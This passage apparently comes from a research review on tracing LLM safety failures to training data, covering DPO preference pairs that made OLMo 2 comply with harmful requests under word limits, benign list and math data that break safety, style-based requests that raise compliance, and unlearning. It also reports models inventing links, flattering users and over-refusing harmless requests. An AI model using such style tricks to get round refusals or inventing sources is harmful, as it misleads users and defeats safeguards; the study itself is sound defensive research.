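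To see what the influential training examples had in common, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The top features for the ordinary influence function concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. The top features for Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and the influence came almost entirely from the bad half of the data.

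The difference is striking, but it comes from one example, and slavery and conspiracy theories are topics as well as signs of malice. Concept Influence measures changes in an activation while the influence function measures changes in loss, so it means little that the top Concept Influence feature scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top influence function feature.

A second test gives some quantitative support. When the researchers removed whole groups of examples that shared an influential feature, removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence had more effect on the evil trait. However, neither test compares matched examples that have the same meaning but different wording.

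Concept Influence scores also reflect any stylistic form mixed into the direction. With the mixed direction (0.6, 0.8) from the first section's worked example, a training example that only taught the model to refuse would outrank one that only made it register harm. The method therefore still needs a matched contrast, even though its target is a direction instead of a text.

### A failure triggered by a word limit

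Researchers usually plant the bad examples for such tests because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, real training data has no labels showing which examples caused a behavior. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire instead traced a failure that arose by accident in the open model OLMo 2 7B.

OLMo's developers first trained the model to imitate example answers, then used direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one. The developers released versions of the model before and after DPO, so researchers can compare the two.

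When asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, both copies always refused. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request, the earlier copy still refused, but the DPO copy complied in 95 of 100 attempts. The limit changes only the form of the request, since a false rumor fits easily into 50 words. Harmful answers also rose sharply across 120 prompts of this kind from real chatbot conversations, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

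To trace the cause, Xiao and Aranguri described both the behavior and the training data as differences between activations:

behavior vector = a(DPO copy's answer) − a(earlier copy's answer)

datapoint vector = a(accepted answer) − a(rejected answer)

Here a is the average activation for an answer, always computed with the model from before DPO. The datapoint vector is similar to projection difference, but it uses the rejected answer where projection difference uses the model's current answer. This suits DPO, which learns from the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers.

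To compute the behavior vectors, the researchers generated 8,000 harmful requests and added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept the 150 requests that drew a harmful answer only from the DPO copy and only with the formatting instructions present. They averaged the 150 behavior vectors to get a probe. They then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by the cosine between each datapoint vector and the probe, changed the data and repeated DPO.

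| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

Swapping the accepted and rejected answers worked better than removing the pairs because it trained the model toward the opposite preference, although it slightly lowered the model's scores on math problems. The top pairs often looked mislabeled, with an accepted answer that complied with a harmful request and a rejected answer that refused. GPT-4o had chosen the accepted answers by grading them against a rubric. If it gave higher grades for following instructions, an insulting poem in the requested style could have scored above a refusal.

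The 84% figure is not directly comparable with the other two. The answers in the dataset came from 20 language models, and the researchers identified the four models whose accepted answers appeared most often near the top of the ranking. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include an answer from at least one of any four, far more than the 8% removed in the first test. Each ranking method also produced a different set of four. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with all 150 behavior vectors separately and used the highest similarity.

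Xiao and Aranguri compared their probe with two other ways to rank the pairs. GPT-5-mini rated how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one, and a gradient method, LESS, was adapted to DPO. The probe gave the largest reduction overall, but both alternatives did better at the smallest number of removals. Scoring the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

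The ranking may depend more on whether the accepted answer refuses than on whether the request is harmful. One of the five lowest-ranked pairs contains a harmless request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, which the accepted answer declined to write. That pair scored about as low as pairs in which the accepted answer declined to write an explicit sexual story. Removing pairs and swapping them also each slightly increased over-refusal, which would be expected if some of the affected pairs had taught the model to answer harmless requests.

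### Why the steering vector needs the formatting instruction

Xiao and Aranguri also added the probe vector to the pre-DPO model's activations. The model then complied with many harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but still refused nearly all of the same requests without one. If the vector simply switched off refusal or harm recognition, it should have affected the responses to both versions of the requests.

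One explanation is that the vector represents giving priority to formatting instructions, so it would have little effect on requests without them. This is plausible because every request used to build the vector included a formatting instruction. The DPO copy's answers presumably followed that instruction and the refusals did not, so the difference between them combines complying with the request, producing harmful content and keeping to a word limit.

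Another explanation is that the vector does represent compliance, but was applied too weakly to overcome the model's refusal of a plain request. The formatting instruction may bring the model close enough to complying that even a weak application of the vector stops the refusal.

The judge comparison gives a little evidence against the first explanation. When the researchers had the judge score each answer on both instruction-following and toxicity, removing the pairs it ranked highest worked no better than using toxicity alone. But this tests which training pairs matter, and the vector could still contain a formatting component that doesn't affect the ranking.

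Two further tests could separate the explanations. If stronger steering made the model comply with harmful requests that have no formatting instructions, the vector would include a general tendency to comply. If steering made the model follow word limits more closely on harmless requests, the vector would include a tendency to follow formatting instructions. Subtracting a vector computed from harmless requests with the same formatting instructions would remove much of this second tendency.

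Whichever explanation is right, the word limit does cause the behavior, but only at the time of the request. The cause in the training data appears to be pairs that rewarded compliance, many of which had no word limit.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Dolci, the successor to this dataset, has similar problems. It contains about 260,000 preference pairs and was used to train OLMo 3. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict Dolci's effects before training a model on it.

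They trained an SAE on a Llama-3.1-8B model and sorted its features into clusters that tend to be active together. For each preference pair and cluster, they computed a number u, which is positive if the cluster's features appear more in the accepted answer and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. They then compared each group of similar pairs with the rest of the dataset:

Δ = (average u inside the group) − (average u outside it)

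The subtraction removes the effect of length, which is one aspect of form. Accepted answers may be longer throughout the dataset and so activate more features of every kind. If u were compared with zero instead, that extra length would look like a preference.

The predicted changes in features closely matched the actual changes after DPO, with an R² of 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). A second version, which predicted changes only for particular kinds of prompt, reached 0.58. The first version mostly detected formatting, stock refusals and an assistant-like tone, so its high score may mean that changes in form are easier to predict than changes in substance, which often depend on a small group of prompts.

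The method did find data that teaches harmful behavior. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes pairs in which the prompt sets a dangerous request in a fictional world without ethics, the accepted answer complies, and the rejected one refuses. DPO made models from 7 to 70 billion parameters comply with harmful requests more often. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so the training may have reduced refusal in general without changing how well they recognize harm.

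Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, says the tracing depended on the release of individual preference pairs, training recipes and intermediate copies of the model. With only the finished model, researchers could have measured the loss of safety but not linked it to particular pairs. Ai2 attributes only part of the loss to the pairs that Goodfire identified.

In another case, the model learned the form of a helpful answer without the substance. After DPO, it added many more links when people asked for resources on sensitive topics, but almost all of them were invented. A rater who prefers answers with links but doesn't click them would teach the model to do this.

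### Removing one concept from the training signal

Having predicted what a dataset will teach, Bhalla and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning parts of it. Their most reliable method, reward shaping, subtracts a concept's score s from the reward r that the model receives for an answer:

r′ = r − λs

The strength λ controls how much the reward for the concept is reduced. Reversing the sign rewards the concept instead, which the researchers used to strengthen refusal of harmful requests. Among the methods they tried, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased these refusals without increasing refusal of harmless requests.

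An experiment on formatting shows how hard it is to isolate a concept. The researchers targeted one of five styles at a time: bold text, emoji, horizontal lines, tables and em dashes. They counted all five with a text search, so the labels were not in doubt. The methods generally reduced the other styles along with the targeted one. A linear probe for a single style behaved more like a probe for decorated formatting in general. SAE features affected the other styles less, but also removed less of the targeted one.

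A probe for harmful compliance could pick up the usual style of harmful answers in the same way, and that would be harder to detect than a change in the number of tables.

The researchers had less success with behaviors limited to a few kinds of prompt. They tried to prevent the invented links, flattery of users with nonsensical physics theories, recognition of benchmark questions, and fan fiction in which fish die from the smell of characters passing gas. All four decreased on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically reliable. DPO still made the fan fiction somewhat more common after the researchers removed the matching pairs. They found many more similar examples in the data from the previous training stage.

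### Attributing refusal to features

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ask which internal features a training example links to refusal. They chose 75 SAE features from Llama-3.2-3B and fitted a simple formula that predicts refusal from them. If X holds the features' activations on a set of test prompts and Y the log-probability that the model replies "I can't", the weights are

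W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where λ keeps the weights from growing too large. The researchers simulated one training step on each of 200 examples and calculated how it changed W. The change has two parts, one from the model representing the prompts differently (ΔX) and one from its being more or less likely to say "I can't" (ΔY).

This division could help separate substance from form. For a feature that responds to requests about religious and ethnic groups, refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones changed the activations by similar amounts. The refusals had a larger effect on the weight because they raised the probability of "I can't" more. The two kinds of example therefore differed mainly in what the model was likely to say, and much less in what it detected.

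Individual training examples often affected unrelated features. An example of refusing to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, as intended. It also strengthened refusal's link with requests about religious and ethnic groups and weakened its link with copyright questions. An example of refusing a sexual question mostly affected a feature for ordinary requests for information, which could lead to over-refusal.

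To test whether such examples matter, the researchers retrained the model with and without them and had a judge label its answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Training data | Judged correct | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.0% | 74% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% |
| Without examples flagged automatically | 80.0% | 96% |
| Without flagged examples that people also judged misdirected | 84.0% | 96% |

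The improvement of 4.5 percentage points over using all the examples amounts to nine answers, and it only brings accuracy back to about where it was before the training. Habibi and colleagues note that they didn't compare this result with that of removing the same number of examples at random.

The method also depends heavily on form. The researchers added "I can't provide this" to the start of every training refusal to match the phrase they were measuring, which covers about 88% of the model's refusals. The formula is a rough summary of the model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusal correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. An example's effect on the formula may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the model.

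### When filtering does no better than chance

In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee report that most of these methods failed on ordinary assistant behaviors. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviors that became more common, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning politically liberal, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behavior, they ranked the examples with an influence function, a probe, activation differences, and an LLM judge. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model.

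For most behaviors, no method did clearly better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the training documents combined "valid" with words such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10% of documents did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. Deleting the markers for bold text from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either. That result is surprising enough to need replication. The exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce, and the probe and the judge were best at finding the relevant examples.

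The same methods worked when the researchers planted the cause themselves, so faulty methods don't explain the failures. In that test, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and, for each method, removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Method | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
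| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Filtering with the influence function removed more of the risky advice than filtering with activation differences, but reduced misalignment much less. Examples with the same label evidently differ in how much they contribute to misalignment.

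The judge's success is unsurprising, since any reader can recognize risky financial advice. How easy a planted behavior is to study may also depend on how researchers planted it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the same planted behavior became consistently harder to interpret when a different process generated the training data.

### What separates the successes from the failures

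Rosser and Lee suggest that much of their fine-tuning brought out behaviors the model already had. An earlier stage of OLMo 3's training included instructions and written reasoning, so the model may already have learned how an assistant behaves. Any examples that made it act more like an assistant could then bring out all of those habits at once.

Their best evidence comes from training on coding problems alone. All the behaviors except refusal became more common, although bold text and validating feelings increased less than the rest. Coding problems presumably contain few political opinions or distressed users, so there was no small set of responsible examples to remove. Refusal appeared only after the researchers added to the coding data the examples that the probe and the judge had ranked highest for refusal.

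This suggests a quick check before any attribution, by training the model on data unrelated to the behavior. If the behavior still appears, ranking training examples is unlikely to find its cause. The check would also have shown that attribution would be difficult for Dolci's fan fiction, which the model had already learned from earlier data.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. When the researchers gave both models the start of an answer to complete, the results suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model to validate feelings, as it had taught refusal, yet filtering didn't reduce this validation. When they repeated the experiment on a copy of the model without the intermediate stage, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

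The measurements also mix behavior with form. The model gave a usable assistant-like answer only 14.5% of the time before fine-tuning, compared with 49% afterward. A model that rambles can't present both sides of an issue, so part of the measured increase in each behavior may only reflect a better ability to answer questions. In one case, the model retrained after filtering barely learned to act as an assistant and scored low on every behavior, which made the filtering appear to reduce references to ethical frameworks.

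The kind of training may also matter. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so subtracting their activations cancels much of the subject and wording of the request. Rosser and Lee studied training on single answers, which allows no such comparison. They also used only 1% of the available data and trained a small set of added parameters, so their results may not carry over to full-scale training.

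Most of the clear successes on unplanted data also concern whether a model refuses. These include OLMo 2's word limits, the weakened safeguards from Dolci, and the one behavior that Rosser and Lee could filter. Refusal is unusually easy to trace because an answer that declines differs from one that complies in almost every word, and relatively few training examples teach refusal. Finding those examples shows what taught the model when to decline, but not where it learned the harmful content it gives when it complies. To trace that content, researchers would need to rank training examples using only answers that comply, comparing answers that contain dangerous detail with equally long and similarly formatted ones that don't.

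## When the format of training data is itself the cause

Suppose a method traces a model's unsafe answers to harmless training examples, most of them bulleted lists. The lists may only share the layout of the unsafe answers, or training on them may make the model more likely to answer harmful requests. The method would rank the examples the same way in either case, so only retraining the model can show which explanation is right.

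As the OLMo 2 case suggested, a format in the request can set off harmful answers without being their cause in the training data.

### Lists and math problems

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's safety. They searched Alpaca and Dolly for the harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones, ranking them once by comparing activations at the last token of each answer and once by comparing gradients.

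They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and gave it 520 harmful requests. A GPT-3.5 judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5, which was 0% before fine-tuning.

| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 closest in activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 closest in gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
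| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, slightly less than the best harmless selection.

Many of the selected examples were lists or math problems. The Alpaca examples ranked highest by activations were all lists, such as five tips for staying positive. When the ranking used gradients and the harmful reference examples were about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 asked for a list. When the reference examples were hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were math or unit conversion problems.

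To test whether these formats mattered, He and colleagues trained the model on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca lists and, separately, on 100 randomly chosen math problems. Compliance was 39.4% with the lists and 56.3% with the math, well above the 13.0% for random data but below the 71.0% for the selected examples. Format seems to explain part of the effect. But lists also tend to cover different subjects from other examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout.

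In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers rewrote only the answers in randomly selected examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. Compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The prompts stayed the same and the content of the answers barely changed, so this is the best evidence that layout was a cause in Llama 2.

The rewritten lists did more damage than real ones. One possible reason is that the prompts for real lists ask for a list, so the model can learn to use the format only when someone requests it. The prompts for the rewritten lists don't ask for one, so the model may learn to begin any answer with "1.", even an answer to a harmful request. He and colleagues similarly suggest that safety training may act mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that begins with a numbered step instead of "I'm sorry" may already be past the point where it would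 have refused.

A model that stops refusing doesn't always produce useful harmful content. One fine-tuned model's tutorial on manipulating people is a list of five items such as "Use guilt". The judge had instructions to mark down vague answers, which may be why it counted 71.0% of answers as harmful while phrase matching counted 94.6%.

### The two-sided anchor

An anchor is a set of reference examples whose average gradient serves as the target of a search. A one-sided anchor contains only harmful answers and scores a training example z by g(z) · g_harm, where g(z) is the example's gradient. He and colleagues added a second anchor, made of safe answers to the same harmful prompts:

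score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Because both sets answer the same prompts, their average gradients should share a part p that comes from the topic and the form of the prompt. Write g_harm = p + h and g_safe = p + s. Then

score(z) = g(z) · (p + h − p − s) = g(z) · (h − s)

The two-sided anchor matches harmful and safe answers on the prompt, so the shared part cancels and an example no longer scores highly just because its prompt resembles a harmful one. Every consistent difference between the harmful and safe answers remains. This includes the dangerous content, but also the layout if the harmful answers are lists and the safe ones are apologies in prose.

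Suppose a gradient has three components, which represent the topic, the layout of the answer (positive for a list, negative for an apology) and the dangerous detail. If g_harm is (6, 3, 1) and g_safe is (6, −3, 0), their difference is (0, 6, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | One-sided score | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prose on a related topic | (4, 0, 0) | 24 | 0 |
| Refusal on a related topic | (4, −3, 0) | 15 | −18 |
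| Harmless list on another topic | (0, 3, 0) | 9 | 18 |
| Dangerous prose on another topic | (0, 0, 3) | 3 | 3 |

The second anchor moves the refusal from near the top to the bottom, which corrects the kind of error that lowered gradient methods' scores in DATE-LM. But it also puts the harmless list first, far above the dangerous prose. The real method may favor form even more, because it used only the first ten tokens of each answer, which contain the list marker or the apology but usually little of the dangerous detail.

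In practice, the cancellation is only approximate. As described earlier, a token's gradient for one weight matrix is δaᵀ, where a is the layer's input. At the first token of the answer, a depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for the harmful and the safe answer. The score for that token is then

(a_z · a) × (δ_z · (δ_harm − δ_safe))

where a_z and δ_z belong to the training example. A similar prompt no longer adds to the score, but it still multiplies it. The researchers also scaled gradients to a standard length, which can leave different amounts of p in the two averages.

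Even so, the second anchor greatly improved the ranking. The table shows compliance with harmful requests after training on the 100 highest-ranked or 100 lowest-ranked examples.

| Dataset | Anchors | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca | Harmful and safe answers | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| Dolly | Harmful answers only | 4.9% | 47.9% |
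| Dolly | Harmful and safe answers | 53.3% | 17.5% |

With one anchor, the examples ranked safest did more damage than those ranked most dangerous. He and colleagues suspected confounding factors, and the shared part p is a natural candidate. If p is large, a one-sided ranking sorts examples mainly by topic and prompt, and damaging lists can end up anywhere in it. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) reran the two-sided method on the same model in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* and also found far more harm than with random examples.

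The two-sided ranking also worked within a single format. On GSM8K, a dataset of grade school math problems, training on the 100 highest-ranked examples gave 53.4% compliance, compared with 41.0% for random ones and 19.4% for the lowest-ranked. The model's math accuracy was about the same each time. Being a math problem can't explain these differences, so the ranking must have picked up something else as well.

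### Styles in requests and in training data

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied the style that a request asks for, first in existing models and then in training data. They collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and had GPT-4o reduce each to its core, so that "create a list of chemical warfare agents" became "chemical warfare agents". Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the original requests than with the reduced ones.

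However, this reduction can remove more than style. A bare phrase is hardly a request. One reduced version also omits a demand for detailed instructions, which changes what a full answer would contain. A cleaner test added six styles to 50 core requests. Average compliance rose by 28.7 percentage points for Shakespearean English, 13.4 for news stories and 10.2 for poems. It rose by only 1.5 points for lists, so asking for a list is a weak jailbreak by itself.

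Training on lists had a larger effect. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions in several versions, which covered the same subjects but asked for a list, a poem, a mixture of styles or no particular style. They then tested the model on harmful requests in each style.

Compliance with harmful requests rose after every kind of training. It rose most overall after training on lists, even when the requests were in other styles. For both lists and poems, the rise was largest when the requests matched the style of the training data. Replacing some of the styled examples with unstyled versions reduced this effect.

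Two controls tested simpler explanations:

- The researchers put the style phrase at either the start or the end of the instruction. Its position made little difference.
- The model might have learned to comply whenever it saw the words "Create a list to", as with a planted trigger. But harmful requests for a list in other words also raised compliance significantly. Sharing only the opening words, without the same meaning, had a much smaller effect.

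The model therefore seems to have learned something about requests for lists in general. This experiment controls content less strictly than the rewriting experiment on Llama 2. GPT-4o wrote a new answer for each version, so a list and a poem about marketing differ in more than layout.

### Refusals in the same style

If a model becomes unsafe because every request in a certain style is answered in its training data, adding some refusals in that style should help. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a defense called SafeStyle, which adds 50 refusals of harmful requests, rewritten in the style of the training data. The table shows how compliance with harmful requests changed, in percentage points, after Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 10,000 harmless examples in the same style as the requests.

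| Style | No safety examples | 50 ordinary safety examples | 50 in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

For lists, ordinary safety examples worked almost as well as matching ones in this model. Matching made a much larger difference for poems and legal documents. On Dolly, which mixes many styles, training without safety examples raised compliance by 41.6 points. Compliance instead fell by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 with matching ones. The advantage of matching may therefore be small on realistic data.

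The same 10,000 lists weakened safety when every request for a list received an answer, but not when a few received refusals. The cause is apparently the link between the style and compliance, and that link depends on the rest of the training data.

With SafeStyle, the model still improved on ordinary requests in the new style. But the researchers used only the harmful half of XSTest, so the effect on harmless requests that look dangerous is unknown. Fifty refusals written as legal documents could also teach a model to refuse some harmless legal requests.

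### Newer models and rival explanations

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, gave the two-sided anchor a harder test. They used it to sort Alpaca and Dolly examples into five groups of 1,000, from most to least risky, and fine-tuned three models on each group. If the ranking is good, the models' harmfulness should fall steadily from the first group to the last. It did in only one of six combinations of model and dataset. With Alpaca, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time after training on the group ranked riskiest, and 26.4% after training on the middle group.

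Their version of the score subtracted two safe averages, each at full weight. In the algebra above, this leaves p − 2p = −p, so the score penalizes examples whose prompts resemble the harmful ones. This penalty may explain some of the failures.

The researchers explain the loss of safety as a gradual drift. They first fine-tuned a model on harmful examples and recorded how its parameters changed. In all six combinations, training on harmless data then moved the parameters steadily in the same direction while measured safety fell. They scored each example by how far it pushes the parameters in this direction, minus how far it pushes them in a safe one. This score ranked the five groups correctly in 10 of 12 settings. However, that figure is optimistic because they chose the starting point for some calculations partly by whether the scores predicted harm well.

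Their work also contains a clear false positive caused by form. Before they corrected for gradient size, examples with short answers tended to get high risk scores even when they did no more damage than those with longer answers. Without the correction, the gap in harm between the first and last groups was 12.5 percentage points instead of 68.7.

Drift doesn't rule out format as a cause, since lists could push the parameters in the harmful direction. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that routes harmful requests to refusals, also leaves format open as a cause. Both explanations describe what changes inside the model, and format is a property of the data that might cause the change.

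A third explanation competes more directly with format. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind the steering repair, argue that safety suffers when training replaces a model's own refusals with answers, even if the requests and answers are harmless. They also trained three newer models on 100 Alpaca examples chosen by the 2024 method. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.59 after training on these examples and 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B showed smaller differences. Llama-3.1-8B had refused only 2% of the selected examples before training, so there were few refusals to replace.

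This explanation fits the weak effect on newer models, but it doesn't easily explain the rewriting experiment on Llama 2. In that experiment, the plain answers and the lists responded to the same prompts, so the model would have refused the same number at the start. Replacing refusals therefore can't explain the 42.5-percentage-point difference between the two. Both causes may be real, and their importance may depend on the model. The evidence that format matters in newer models comes mainly from the style experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, which used at least ten times as many training examples.

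### A test for a causal format

Researchers can test whether a format is a cause by varying it while holding the content fixed, retraining the model and comparing the results. The test needs two sets of examples, those the attribution method flagged and an equal number chosen at random, with the answers in each set written in two formats. The results for Llama 2 on Alpaca cover three of these four combinations.

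| Examples | Without the list format | As lists |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 55.5% |
| Flagged by activations | Untested | 71.0% |

The top row shows that adding the format is enough to cause harm. The format accounts for 42.5 of the 58 percentage points between random and flagged examples, or about 73%. With randomly chosen real lists instead, at 39.4%, the share would be about 46%.

Filling the empty cell would show whether the harm from the flagged examples depends on their list format. If compliance fell to about 13% when they were rewritten as prose, the format would be responsible for nearly all of their effect. If it stayed near 71%, the format would contribute little or nothing to the harm from these examples, even though lists can cause harm elsewhere. A result in between would mean that both the format and something else contribute.

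The comparison is fair only if nothing but the format changes. The prompts should stay the same, as should the facts and length of the answers. The prose versions should go through a similar rewrite, since rewriting can change the tone or simplify the content. Each version also needs several training runs, because results can vary widely between runs. Compliance after training on random Alpaca examples had a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points across five runs, and for random GSM8K problems it was 17.5. The harmful test requests should come in several styles, because testing only one could miss or exaggerate the effect.

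Retraining can also produce a false positive. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on several tasks, including multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard 3 labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so the models seemed dangerous when the training format had only made them incoherent. As with steering, researchers should check that answers are coherent before counting the harmful ones.

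## Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge or only its expression

Once researchers have found the training examples behind a harmful answer, they could undo what the model learned from them by retraining it without them, but this is too expensive to repeat for every dangerous topic. Unlearning changes the trained model instead. A model that no longer gives a dangerous answer in its familiar form may still be able to give it in another, so researchers testing unlearning can also confuse form with substance.

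### Removal and suppression

Unlearning can remove knowledge from a model or only suppress it in the model's answers. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by which of these their designers intended. They define the task as bringing the unlearned model's outputs as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. This definition compares only outputs, so two models could pass the same test questions even if only one of them still stores the knowledge.

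Researchers disagree about whether suppression is enough for dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues suggest that privacy law may demand removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may need only suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model must truly forget hazardous knowledge, becoming equivalent to one retrained without it, and concludes that no method it reviewed achieves this. The answer depends partly on who has access, since suppression may stop a casual user of a company's chatbot but not a determined attacker with a copy of the model's weights. Knowledge that was supposedly removed has often been recovered.

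### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on texts in a "forget set", which makes them less likely. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, the method minimizes

log π(y|x)

The log-probability has no lower limit, so the method has no natural stopping point. For a single token with probability p, the slope of log p with respect to the token's raw score is 1 − p. The slope is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, so the push gets stronger as the token becomes less likely. If training continues long enough, it damages the whole model. Researchers therefore usually add a second loss to preserve the model's behavior on a "retain set" of texts it should still handle well.

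A high loss on harmful answers is not enough to stop a model from giving them. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), an early work on the method, reports that this loss passed 60 after about 200 batches of training, yet the model kept giving harmful answers until about 1,000 batches. A likely reason is that the loss covers only the exact answers in the forget set, and the model could still give other harmful ones.

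Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows gradient ascent down. It minimizes

−(2/β) log σ(−β log r), where r = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Here π_ref is the probability before unlearning, σ again turns a number into a probability, and β is a setting. Differentiating this gives the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). If β is 1, the multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before and 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely.

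Other methods teach the model what to say instead. Rejection tuning trains it to answer "I don't know" to questions about the unwanted topic. Developers can also use direct preference optimization, with a refusal as the accepted answer and the model's original answer as the rejected one. Both methods train the form of the answer without directly targeting the stored knowledge.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations. It picks a random direction u of length 1 and a size c, then trains the model to reduce

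Σ ‖h(t) − cu‖² + α Σ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The first sum runs over the tokens of hazardous texts and pushes each activation h(t) toward the same meaningless vector. The second runs over the tokens of ordinary texts and keeps each activation close to its original value, h₀(t). The setting α balances the two. Later layers then receive little usable information about hazardous texts, and the model often writes gibberish. Ren and colleagues classify RMU as suppression and gradient ascent as an attempt at removal.

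### Unlearning one phrasing of an unsafe answer

If unlearning removes the substance of an unsafe answer, the effect should carry over to other answers with the same meaning. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*.

They wrote 40 unsafe prompts that all asked how to make something harmful without the police noticing. Each prompt had three training answers:

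- **Target:** an unsafe answer that begins "You can try the following steps to make" the item.
- **Paraphrase:** an unsafe answer that begins "To make" the item, "you need to".
- **Refusal:** "I can not assist you with" the item.

The researchers trained the model on the three sets of answers one after another, in each of the six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn only the target answers, while tracking the log-probabilities of all three sets.

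The target and the paraphrase do the same thing in different words, so comparing them varies only form. The refusal answers the same prompt and names the same item, but declines. If unlearning affects only wording, only the target should fall. If it also affects compliance, which the target and paraphrase share, the paraphrase should fall too and end up below the refusal. If it damages the model in general, all three should fall.

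Measuring only the target would be misleading. Suppose the model gives the target 40% of the time, the paraphrase 40% and the refusal 20%. If unlearning eliminates the target and the other two keep their proportions, the model gives the paraphrase 67% of the time and refuses 33%. A test for the target wording would show complete success, although the model still complies with two-thirds of requests.

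The outcomes began to differ after the fifth pass through the forget set and were clear by the tenth.

| Training order | Unsafe answers that unlearning suppressed |
|---|---|
| Refusal, paraphrase, target | Target only |
| Paraphrase, refusal, target | Target only |
| Refusal, target, paraphrase | Target only |
| Paraphrase, target, refusal | Target only |
| Target, paraphrase, refusal | Both |
| Target, refusal, paraphrase | Both |

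In four of the six orders, unlearning suppressed one form of the unsafe answer and left its equivalent in place. In the other two, where the model learned the target first, both unsafe answers fell below the refusal. Two orders picked at random from the six would be this pair one time in 15, so more runs are needed to confirm the pattern.

The experiment tests whether the model will comply, not whether it has dangerous knowledge. The training answers are only openings and contain no dangerous instructions. A model that has lost both openings might still know how to make the item. All 40 prompts also share one template, so the result might differ for requests in other forms.

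### Why the order of training matters

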